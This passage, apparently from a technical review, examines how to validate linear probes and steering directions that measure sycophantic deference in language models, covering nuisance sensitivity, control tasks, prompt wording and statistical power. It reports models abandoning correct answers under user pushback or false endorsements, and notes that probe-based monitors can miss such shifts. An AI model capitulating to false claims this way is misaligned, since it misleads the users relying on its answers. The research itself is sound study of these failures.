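In the restaurant review test on Qwen, nine probes were equally good by the usual measure, yet rewriting only what a review said about the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the class gap. The synonym swaps typically moved scores by 1% to 6%, so editing the text doesn't by itself explain the larger shifts.

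Choosing the most accurate probe, or checking that its score responds to the target, doesn't rule out a response to other properties. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting. When an edit changed only the opinion of the service, the scores of the most accurate restaurant probes moved by 84% to 119% of the gap, as they should, but many of these probes still responded strongly to the food.

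In the Amazon reviews, when both features had the same 90% correlation in training, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If probes relied on natural associations, they should have relied more on negation, which appears in 64% of ordinary negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. Klein concludes that a probe's own training data creates the reliance.

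Researchers can't ignore a nuisance feature just because it has little to do with deference. For example, apologies are only weakly related to whether a model gives in, but a probe trained on apologetic concessions and blunt refusals will probably rely on apologies.

Balancing the training data removed most of the directional effect. The average shift of the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both kinds of Amazon review, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews in Qwen. Scores for individual restaurant reviews still typically moved by 0.25, but the rises and falls mostly cancelled out. Shifts of this size could be acceptable when averaging over thousands of conversations, but might be too large when scoring a single one. Part of the remaining effect may come from the model itself. Its directions for liking the food and liking the service had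 a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so text that moves its activations along one direction also moves them along the other.

### Choosing a probe on conflicting cases

Researchers can't always balance their data, because some combinations may be rare. Klein's alternative is to fit many probes and choose the one that does best on conflicting cases, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, this reduced sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered AUROC by 0.012. When the candidates also included probes fitted after removing the nuisance direction, sensitivity fell to 0.34 and AUROC dropped by 0.007. For the biographies in Qwen, sensitivity fell from 0.22 to 0.13 with ordinary probes and to 0.03 with the extra candidates.

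Accuracy on conflicting cases isn't enough by itself, because a score that reversed the nuisance, giving high marks to reviews whose writers hated the food, would classify them all correctly. Klein therefore fitted the probes on ordinary labels and also tracked their AUROC on ordinary data.

These tests depend on clean edits. Klein had two LLM judges check every pair and kept only those where both found that the target was unchanged and the edit had caused no other serious problem. The judges accepted 93% of the biography edits but only 41% of the restaurant edits, which left 86 pairs. According to human labels for the restaurant reviews, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, up from 83% before filtering. However, the judges also rejected half of the edits that people considered correct, so the remaining pairs may be unrepresentative.

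Klein tested the judges further by planting errors in good edits. At most 8% of edits that reversed the opinion got past both judges, compared with up to 18% of edits that changed its strength. Negation was the hardest nuisance to isolate. One edit turned "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary", which is much fainter praise. Two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong. The ranking of probes by sensitivity stayed similar whichever filter Klein used, so the comparison between probes is more trustworthy than the exact shifts, especially for restaurants.

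### A proposed version for deference

Researchers could apply Klein's method to deference as follows. This is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Start with conversations in which the model says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the user insists on 1991. The last reply either accepts 1991 or keeps 1989. The target edit swaps only the year. The nuisance edits leave the year alone, and each has its own risk:

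| Nuisance | Example of an edit | How it could change the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness | Add "Thanks for raising this" | "Good point" can sound like partial agreement |
| Apology | Add "Sorry for the confusion" | "Sorry for my mistake" implies that 1989 was wrong |
| Hedging | Change "It fell" to "I believe it fell" | The model now commits less firmly to its answer |
| Reply length | Add a sentence about the city | The extra sentence may support one of the dates |
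| Topic | Swap in another event and its two dates | The model may be less sure of the new answer |

The researcher makes each edit both in replies that give in and in replies that hold firm, and has people check a sample. If replies that give in score 2 on average and firm ones score −1, the gap is 3. An apology that adds 1.2 to the average score then gives a sensitivity of 1.2/3, or 0.4. The probes are worth fitting twice, once on data where apologies accompany 90% of concessions and few refusals, and once on balanced data. Placebo edits should change as much text as the real ones, unlike Klein's synonym swaps, which changed less text than the restaurant rewrites.

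Hedging is likely to cause the most trouble, for the same reason that negation did. "I believe it fell in 1989" is a weaker commitment than "It fell in 1989", so a good deference probe might correctly respond to the difference. A researcher has to decide beforehand whether a less confident refusal to defer counts as partial deference.

The test works best for a frozen model reading someone else's transcript, where only the text matters. With a probe on the answering model, editing a finished reply shows how the model processes text it is given, which may differ from how it processes text it writes itself. If the probe reads activations before the reply, the researcher has to edit the user's message instead, perhaps by making the objection gentler. But a gentler objection may make the model less likely to give in, in which case the score should fall. The researcher would need to compare the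 model's answers to both versions and count a change in the score as an error only if the answers stay the same.

### Control tasks

A more common check is the control task, which addresses the worry that a flexible probe may succeed mostly because of what the probe itself can learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's result depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on the representation it is applied to.

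Hewitt and Liang fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can only get these labels right by recognising each word and memorising its made-up label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

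| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good argument for linear probes. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could identify individual words more easily in the first layer and used word identity as a shortcut.

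Selectivity doesn't show which concept a probe has found. Suppose a deference probe responds only to politeness, and politeness matches the deference label in 95% of the examples. The probe will be about 95% accurate. If its accuracy on a control task with random labels is 55%, its selectivity is 40 points, which is high. Politeness is a real property of the text that the activations represent well, so the probe can detect it without memorising examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. In this example they would encode politeness, and the probe would be a poor measure of deference despite its high selectivity.

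Control tasks have other problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective probe tested. However, the paper's other experiments suggested it was the most selective.

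A control can be more useful if it targets a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes detected something besides position.

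The same idea would suit experiments with scripted objections, such as those of Baez and colleagues, who challenged their models with ten stock phrases. A control probe trained on labels shuffled among conversations with the same phrase could learn which phrases tend to make the model give in, but nothing about the individual replies. If the real probe did better than this control, the difference would have to come from something other than the choice of phrase.

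### The wording of the training prompts

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a direction built from two contrasting kinds of prompt depends on how the researcher words them. The probes were for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size.

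Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. Noël derived a direction from each pair and scored it by the AUROC at its best layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Both of the earlier, contradictory findings fall within this range, so a researcher could get either result by choosing the wording.

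The directions also depended on the wording. When Noël kept the same pair of framings but changed the tasks, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the framings changed, the average similarity was 0.37. The units of the activations were the same in both comparisons, so the units can't explain the difference.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Much more came from different framings ranking the models differently, which adding more test questions can't fix. Noël calculates that a reliable comparison would need about nine framings if models differ as much as the published results suggest. If they differ only as much as these four Qwen models did, even an unlimited number of framings wouldn't be enough without more test questions. Four models are a small sample, and Noël's framings may have been unusually varied. The pattern held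 in two other model families, though the figures differed.

Noël also tested meaningless directions. One earlier study had built its direction from pairs of prompts, and Noël randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation version. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect, the published value for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.190. The meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompt was formatted. Across four models, they reached 70% to 116% of the published values. Such high scores can occur because taking the best of many layers favours lucky results, and because the two classes of test prompt looked so different that a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

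A deference direction built from prompts has the same weakness. "Always accept the user's corrections," "be agreeable" and "the user is an expert" all ask for deference, but they may give quite different directions. To claim that one model is more deferential than another, a researcher should build a direction from each of several wordings and report the score for each.

### Rules for admitting a probe

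Setting a test's pass marks in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Wu and Shi (2026) did this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a study of how models interpret motives. In their scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and may report him. Language models attribute less malice to Dr Bauer than people do. Wu and Shi wanted to know whether the malice was missing from the models' activations as well as their answers.

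They trained probes on short texts about 70 everyday events, with each event in four versions that stated different motives, and applied them to Gemma 4 12B. On their scale, 0 is the average reading for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 is the average for texts that state the motive itself. They used a layer only if its probe met these conditions:

- Its AUROC was at least 0.8 on events it hadn't seen in training.
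- Adding "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon" moved the reading by less than 0.2.
- For the probe that detects a wish to harm, a sentence denying the motive gave a reading below 0.5.

The denial check is especially useful for showing whether a probe relies on vocabulary. "Dr Bauer did this although he did not want to harm Dr Schmitt" contains the word "harm", so a probe that relied on vocabulary would give it a high reading. For deference, an equivalent sentence would be "I'm not going to switch to 1991 just because you disagree". It mentions switching, the user's date and the disagreement, but the model keeps its original answer.

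These checks are weaker than they may seem. Wu and Shi's training data for the harm probe already included denials, labelled as not showing the motive, so the denial check tests whether the probe can handle a familiar kind of sentence in a new story. They ran this check for only one of the four motives. The tolerance of 0.2 for an irrelevant sentence is large, since giving Dr Bauer a grudge against Dr Schmitt raised the harm reading by only 0.24.

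Wu and Shi also checked whether the probes could detect motives that were present. When the scenario said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. This makes the low readings in the original scenario more informative, which were 0.10 to 0.16 when he reported the fraud to the clinic or the authorities. The self-interest probe did less well. A sentence describing a rivalry for the same position raised the model's own ratings of self-interest by 0.50 on the same kind of scale, but raised the probe's reading by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. The probe seems to have missed a motive that clearly affected the model's answers, so a low reading from it is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent self-interest.

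### From single questions to conversations

A probe can pass all its tests on one kind of input and fail on another. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to detect questions that can't be answered, such as a maths problem with a missing quantity. On single questions, the average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 in every model. They then applied these probes to 423 conversations in which the user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. The probes should have classified each task as missing information until the user had given enough details to complete it.

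In three of the four models, AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where single-turn probes usually work best. Values below 0.5 are worse than guessing, because the score tended to be higher when the user had already given enough information, which is the wrong direction. Even at the layer that worked best on the conversations, one of the first two, AUROC was only 0.77 to 0.85. In most conversations, the probe scores indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information.

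The activations still contained the information, since AUROC rose to between 0.925 and 0.935 when Kamiński and colleagues trained new probes on the conversations. However, a conversation is more likely to be complete near its end, and a score based only on a message's position in the conversation reached 0.934. When the comparison was limited to messages at the same position, the new probes' AUROC fell to about 0.80, and a word-count classifier got 0.79. The new probes may therefore have learned only what the words and position reveal, and the single-turn probes failed to detect even that.

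A probe can also transfer to a second dataset for the wrong reason. Two of Kamiński and colleagues' datasets mix answerable questions with ones that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered maths. In both, the answerable questions come from trivia collections and the unanswerable ones were written separately. A word-count classifier trained on one dataset reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so a probe that transferred between them might only be distinguishing trivia from philosophy.

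Deference research has the same divide, for example between Huang and Cai's single-turn measure and their longer version with a planted verdict. A probe fitted to the single-turn version might detect that the model agrees with the user. In the longer version, the probe also has to distinguish agreement from a change of mind. Researchers would need to test the probe on the longer conversations before using it there, and check whether its AUROC is near 0.5 or well below it.

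### When a probe finds nothing

An AUROC near 0.5 can mean that the activations contain no linear signal. It can also mean that the experiment was too small or the signal too rare. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how to tell these explanations apart for probes that detect demographic information such as gender. Their test sentences came in pairs, such as one about a man and one about a woman. When every sentence contained a demographic word, the probes had an AUROC of 1.0 in all six language models. When only 30% did, and the rest had random labels, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 in the same models.

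Simple arithmetic explains most of the fall. If the demographic words are easy to detect, the best probe ranks a positive and a negative sentence correctly whenever at least one of them contains such a word. If neither does, it has to guess. With a share α of sentences containing such a word, the highest possible AUROC is about

1 − (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3, neither sentence has a demographic word in 49% of comparisons, so the maximum AUROC is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. A more flexible probe can't exceed this, because those sentences don't contain the information it would need. Similarly, a deference probe's AUROC could drop if researchers tested it on ordinary conversations in which users rarely push back, even if it worked perfectly on every conversation that contained pressure.

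Hai and Li also give a rule for how many test examples an experiment needs. If half of them are positive, the number is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 (AUROC − 0.5)²)

Here z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real signal. With 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the numerator is about 6.2, so a true AUROC of 0.70 requires about 52 independent examples and one of 0.58 requires about 320. Cross-validation, in which researchers rotate which examples they hold out, makes the results more variable, and Hai and Li recommend nearly doubling these sample sizes when using it. They also warn against averaging results over several random splits of the same data as if each split were a separate experiment. In their simulations with no signal, this produced false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

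These numbers help interpret Aamir and Bin Adil's AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.55 for capitulation, which came from fewer than 50 questions per model. Conversations about the same question aren't independent, so the effective sample size was between the number of questions and the number of conversations. That probably gave them a reasonable chance of detecting an AUROC of 0.70, their pass mark. But the sample was far too small to distinguish 0.58 from guessing, so they could easily have missed a weak direction. Hai and Li would call a null result for such a weak signal "underpowered".

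## Experiments that change the activations

Even a probe that responds only to deference might detect something that the model never uses. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations, A and B, both rise when the model is about to give in, but later layers use only A to choose the answer. A probe on B would predict the outcome as well as a probe on A, but setting B to zero would not change the answer. Researchers tell these cases apart by altering the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

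Parts of a single probe direction can differ in how much they affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, to find which parts of the direction mattered. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction flipped behaviour on 6.8% of statements. Removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and a strong estimated influence on the output flipped it on 12.1%.

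### Adding and removing a direction

Let v be a direction scaled to length 1. To add it, researchers change the activations h at a chosen layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove it, they subtract the part of h that lies along v, which they call projecting it out:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

For example, if h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score along v is h·v = 3. Adding the direction with α = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), which scores 5. Removing it with α = 1 gives (3.2, −2.4), which scores 0. Adding tests whether more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

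Removing v from the activations sets the score along v to 0, which can be a much larger change than the difference between deferential and firm conversations. If deferential conversations score about 30 and firm ones about 20, removal lowers a deferential conversation's score by about 30, when lowering it by about 10 would match the firm ones.

The weights of a good probe also may not make a good steering direction. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, and warming a thermometer doesn't warm the room. In the earlier example with yielding and reply length, logistic regression gave a direction near (1, −1), although yielding moved the activations along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would push the activations in a direction that neither yielding nor length moves them.

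*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem in real models. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on the model improved steering substantially, often matching steering with the difference of means, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes had been relying partly on patterns that helped them classify but had little effect on the model.

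### A 99.6% probe that barely steers

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports a large gap between detecting capitulation and changing it. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions from the 817 in TruthfulQA, then objected to the answers with phrases such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They fitted logistic regression probes to detect whether the model kept a right answer or switched to a wrong one. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate.

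They then steered the models along the probes' directions. They tried the residual stream, the attention heads whose probes did best, and the MLPs, which are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. For comparison, they tried random directions and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful. "Flips" in this table are the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge:

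| Change to the model | Gemma, correct after challenge | Gemma, flips | Llama, correct after challenge | Llama, flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.6% | 40.7% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Truthfulness prompt | 48.1% | 40.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 46.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| MLPs, probe direction | 39.6% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 53.6% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
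| Attention heads, random direction | 42.7% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 42.7% |

Steering Gemma's residual stream raised its accuracy after the challenge by 4.3 points but didn't reduce flips, so there is no sign that it made the model hold firm more often. The prompt raised Gemma's accuracy after the challenge mostly by improving its first answers, from 52.4% correct to 62.8%. Only changing the activations of attention heads reduced Gemma's flips.

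Even that reduction is small. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, 35 of 86 correct answers flipped without steering and 31 of 90 flipped with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for Llama is much stronger, since steering halved the flips. However, a random direction in the attention heads produced about a third of that drop, and accuracy after the challenge was almost as high with the truthfulness prompt as with steering.

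The probe behind the 99.6% figure could have done very well by detecting phrases in the model's second answer, which the labelled dialogues included. In the paper's example of a flip, that answer begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies". In its example of holding firm, the answer begins "I understand your doubt, but actually". The paper doesn't specify which token the probe read or report a word-count control. Aamir and Bin Adil, who read the activations before the reply, barely beat guessing. They used smaller models and a different kind of probe, but the timing could explain much of the gap.

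There are at least two possible reasons why the residual-stream direction steers badly. It may mostly represent apologies, or it may be useful for classification without matching how the activations change when the model gives in. Steering with the difference of means on the same dialogues would help distinguish between these explanations.

The heads' direction seems to affect more than tone. Asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, Gemma first gave the right answer, humans. After the challenge, the unsteered model apologised and switched to the Stegosaurus, while the steered model apologised in nearly the same words but kept its answer. This is only one published example, but it matters because steering changed the model's final position and left its politeness nearly the same. Researchers could count how often this happens across the whole test set.

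### Deference to sources and to users

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, had more success with the residual stream, using differences of means. They asked whether deferring to a source and deferring to a user depend on the same thing inside a model. Each trivia question had one right and one wrong option, and the prompt endorsed the wrong one. The endorsement began either "According to the verified source, the answer is" or "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is".

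The source direction is the average activations with the source's endorsement minus the average without it. The user direction is computed the same way. The control is an assistant direction, the difference in activations between a model acting as its usual assistant and the same model playing other characters. If models follow sources only because they are acting as obedient assistants, removing the assistant direction should work as well as removing the source direction.

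The table gives the change in how often each model chose the endorsed wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorsed it | When the user endorsed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| GPT-OSS | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
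| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo-2 | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2 | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

Qwen3.5 has the clearest separation. When Kumar and Chopra removed the matching direction, both kinds of compliance fell to about 17%. Compliance with users started lower, at about 59%, so its drop of 41.6 points was nearly as complete as the other kind's drop of 69.6 points.

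The separation in OLMo-3.1 is one-way. Removing the user direction had no effect on deference to sources, but removing the source direction reduced deference to users slightly more than removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced source compliance at least as much as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra left that model out of their causal claim.

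The source and user directions are almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. In GPT-OSS the similarity is 0.995, so the part of the source direction perpendicular to the user direction is only a tenth as long as the whole. Yet removing the source direction lowered source compliance by 77.5 points, while removing the user direction lowered it by only 9.4. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, and that the small part where they differ determines whose endorsement the model follows. They present this as an interpretation because they didn't isolate the shared part.

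Another possibility is that the two removals change the activations by different amounts. Each sets a score to zero rather than to its value without an endorsement. If the activations are much larger than the effect of the endorsement, a slight difference between the directions could matter a great deal, for reasons unrelated to sources or users.

Kumar and Chopra's second experiment is less open to this objection. They averaged activations over the words of the endorsement, took the difference between the source and user versions, and subtracted the part that both endorsements shared. They then added the result to the activations at those words without changing the text. Pushing source endorsements toward the user version reduced compliance by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1, and pushing user endorsements toward the source version raised it by similar amounts.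 These shifts closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance between the two kinds of endorsement. Random and shuffled placements had almost no effect in Qwen3.5. The source versions also described the source as verified, so the direction may represent reliability as well as who is speaking.

### Adding an endorsement that isn't there

Kumar and Chopra also fitted an authority direction, which represents how activations change when a source endorses either the right or the wrong answer. Adding it to prompts without any endorsement turned 58.8% of right answers wrong in OLMo-3.1 and 16.1% in Qwen3.5. Adding a direction fitted in the same way to a plain factual note turned at most 2.9% wrong in any model. They conclude that the authority direction is one cause of models following a wrong source.

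However, these prompts listed two options without endorsing either, so a model that abandoned the right answer for any reason would probably choose the wrong one. The flips are good evidence that the direction affects answers, but weaker evidence that the model was deferring to an imagined source.

In longer dialogues where a user kept repeating a false claim, adding the direction also made GPT-OSS give in 91% of the time, up from 39%. In one published dialogue, the steered model stopped correcting the user and later fell into repetitive loops, which the LLM judge counted as accepting the claim. Part of the increase may therefore come from damaged replies.

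Gemma 4 often followed wrong sources, but the authority direction gave little control over this behavior. Removing the direction lowered compliance only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding it flipped 10.6% of right answers in one run and 1.7% in a repeat. Scores along the direction rose as the endorsement sounded more authoritative, and Kumar and Chopra infer that the direction tracks the endorsement without controlling the answer.

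Detection was also poor in Gemma 4, so this result is weak evidence that a concept can be easy to detect but have no effect. At the selected position, a linear classifier distinguished prompts with and without the wrong endorsement with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60, while a classifier given only details of the endorsement's style reached 0.79. The simplest explanation may be that the procedure never found a good direction in this model.

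### Agreeing with true and false claims

A direction for deference should also distinguish giving in from agreeing with a user who is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in the early layers, become nearly perpendicular by layer 25, and move somewhat closer again from layer 30.

The researchers then added each of these directions, and a third one for praise, to Qwen3-30B's activations. Averaged over layers, steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two by at most about 1 point. Steering along the other directions changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points and praise by 9.3, again with little effect on the other behaviours. Steering praise was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed praise by 38.8 points and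 the most affected other behaviour by 7.9.

The effects were much smaller on TruthfulQA questions, where the researchers didn't first check that the model knew the answers. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with false claims from 49.8% to 45.3%. Correct agreement barely changed, but it started at 6.2%, so it had little room to fall.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result for Llama 3 8B. Buchan presented both sides of each topic in separate conversations, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is probably going along with the user, while one that agrees with only one side may have a stable preference. Testing only one side can't distinguish these cases. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected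 the reverse.

Buchan subtracted the average activations before agreement from those before disagreement, at layer 8, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. Agreement on the topics where the model had accepted both sides fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements, which had started about as high, fell by 14%. The direction wasn't specific to sycophancy, since it also made the model less likely to confirm that the Earth is round.

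The selectivity also depended on the prompt. The main experiment prompted the model to act like a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model accepted only 5% of the statements it had accepted with the friendly prompt. A moderate dose of steering lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% with the neutral prompt, but by only 3% with the friendly one.

### Whether these results conflict

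Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement. These comparisons should give different directions even in the same model.

In a simplified example, a model's activations have two numbers. One is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees. The other is 1 if the reply's answer is true and −1 if it is false. If the data contain all four combinations equally often, the differences of means are:

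| Comparison | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophantic agreement minus all other replies | (4/3, −4/3) |
| Genuine agreement minus all other replies | (4/3, 4/3) |
| All agreement minus all disagreement | (2, 0) |

The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are perpendicular, although the model has no number for sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two directions are the same in the early layers. This would happen if those layers hadn't yet computed what was true, because the number for what is true would be near zero there. The direction for agreement in general lies halfway between the two. Buchan likewise found that the steering direction overlapped about equally with the activation patterns for the two kinds of agreement.

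This model would also allow selective steering. Adding the vector (4/3, −4/3) pushes toward agreement and toward false answers. Both effects favour accepting a false claim, but they oppose each other on a true one, so genuine agreement changes little.

The two results are therefore compatible, but the perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for a separate sycophancy mechanism than they seem. Vennemeyer and colleagues took eight of their nine datasets from Marks and Tegmark, who had found directions for truth in such statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, but average scores along the sycophantic direction could help settle this. If the model combines agreement with truth, genuine agreement should score above correct disagreement, but if it has a dedicated feature for sycophancy, both should score equally low.

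Buchan's evidence that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently has a similar weakness. Most of the topics where the model accepted both sides were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, while the factual statements were about things like vaccines and the moon landing. The activation patterns could differ because of the subject matter.

### One direction or several

Deference can look like one direction or several, depending partly on what researchers compare. Kumar and Chopra found nearly identical directions for sources and users, with a small difference that seemed to matter. Jain and colleagues found that their three modes of sycophancy shared a dominant direction, with smaller parts specific to each. Separate directions can also give better control. Baez and colleagues lowered sycophancy on opinions to 7% using separate factual and opinion vectors, but only to 14%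 using a combined one.

Steering with a general sycophancy direction can also have little effect on the deference a researcher cares about. Kumar and Chopra fitted such a direction from standard examples and tuned its layer and strength for each of three models. Steering with it changed compliance with the self-described expert by at most 2.8 points but reduced compliance with sources by 3.3 to 17.0 points, even though the method is meant to reduce sycophancy toward users.

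Experiments that change a model's weights suggest that sycophancy is more localised. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traced sycophancy in ten of eleven models to the dominant part of a single MLP weight matrix. Shrinking that part cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. The edit failed in Mistral-7B, where compliance was spread more widely.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results from steering MLPs in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Steering adds the same vector for every input, whereas the effect of editing a matrix depends on the input. A behaviour could therefore depend heavily on one matrix even if adding a single vector can't control it.

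### What steering adds to a measurement

Successful steering is evidence that a direction can affect the model's answer, and a probe's accuracy alone can't provide that evidence. But the effect may come from pushing the activations far outside their normal range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a particular task. The vectors worked when they were 26 times as large as the natural change in activations in a Llama model and 77 times as large in a Qwen model, but they had almost no effect at the natural size.

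Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested natural values directly in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to be sycophantic or not, and fitted a difference-of-means direction at layer 20. Steering along this direction gave strong control, lowering an LLM judge's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7.

They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced its score along this direction with the score from the matching non-sycophantic run. This removed 29.7% of the instruction's effect on which answer the model preferred. Replacing everything at that layer except the direction removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The direction carries some of the difference between sycophantic and ordinary runs, but apparently not most of it. A monitor that used only this direction could miss changes in the rest of the activations.

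There is a similar gap between adding a direction and removing it. Jain and colleagues injected the directions for two modes of sycophancy into neutral runs, which reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one mode and 86% for the other. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model also carries the information in other ways. If so, a direction may be relevant even when removing it has little effect, and a successful injection doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

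A direction can be a poor measure of deference even if the model relies on it. The earlier probe trained on polite concessions and blunt refusals gave politeness as much weight as yielding. Steering with its direction would still increase yielding, because half of the direction represents yielding, and the experiment would succeed. Steering therefore can't replace tests of nuisance sensitivity, which are needed to remove politeness from the score.

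Steering is also of little use for testing probes on a separate reader model. Removing a direction from that model may change how it interprets the transcript, but can't change the answers the assistant has already written.

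## Probes, LLM judges and word lists on the same text

A word list, an LLM judge and a probe on a separate reader model can all score the same finished transcript, so researchers can compare them reply by reply. They often disagree, and finding out why takes some work. If they always agreed, the word list would be the best choice, because it needs almost no compute and anyone can check it by hand.

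### Counting hedges

A carefully built word list comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four models judge 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measured how confident the models' explanations sounded:

net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / number of words

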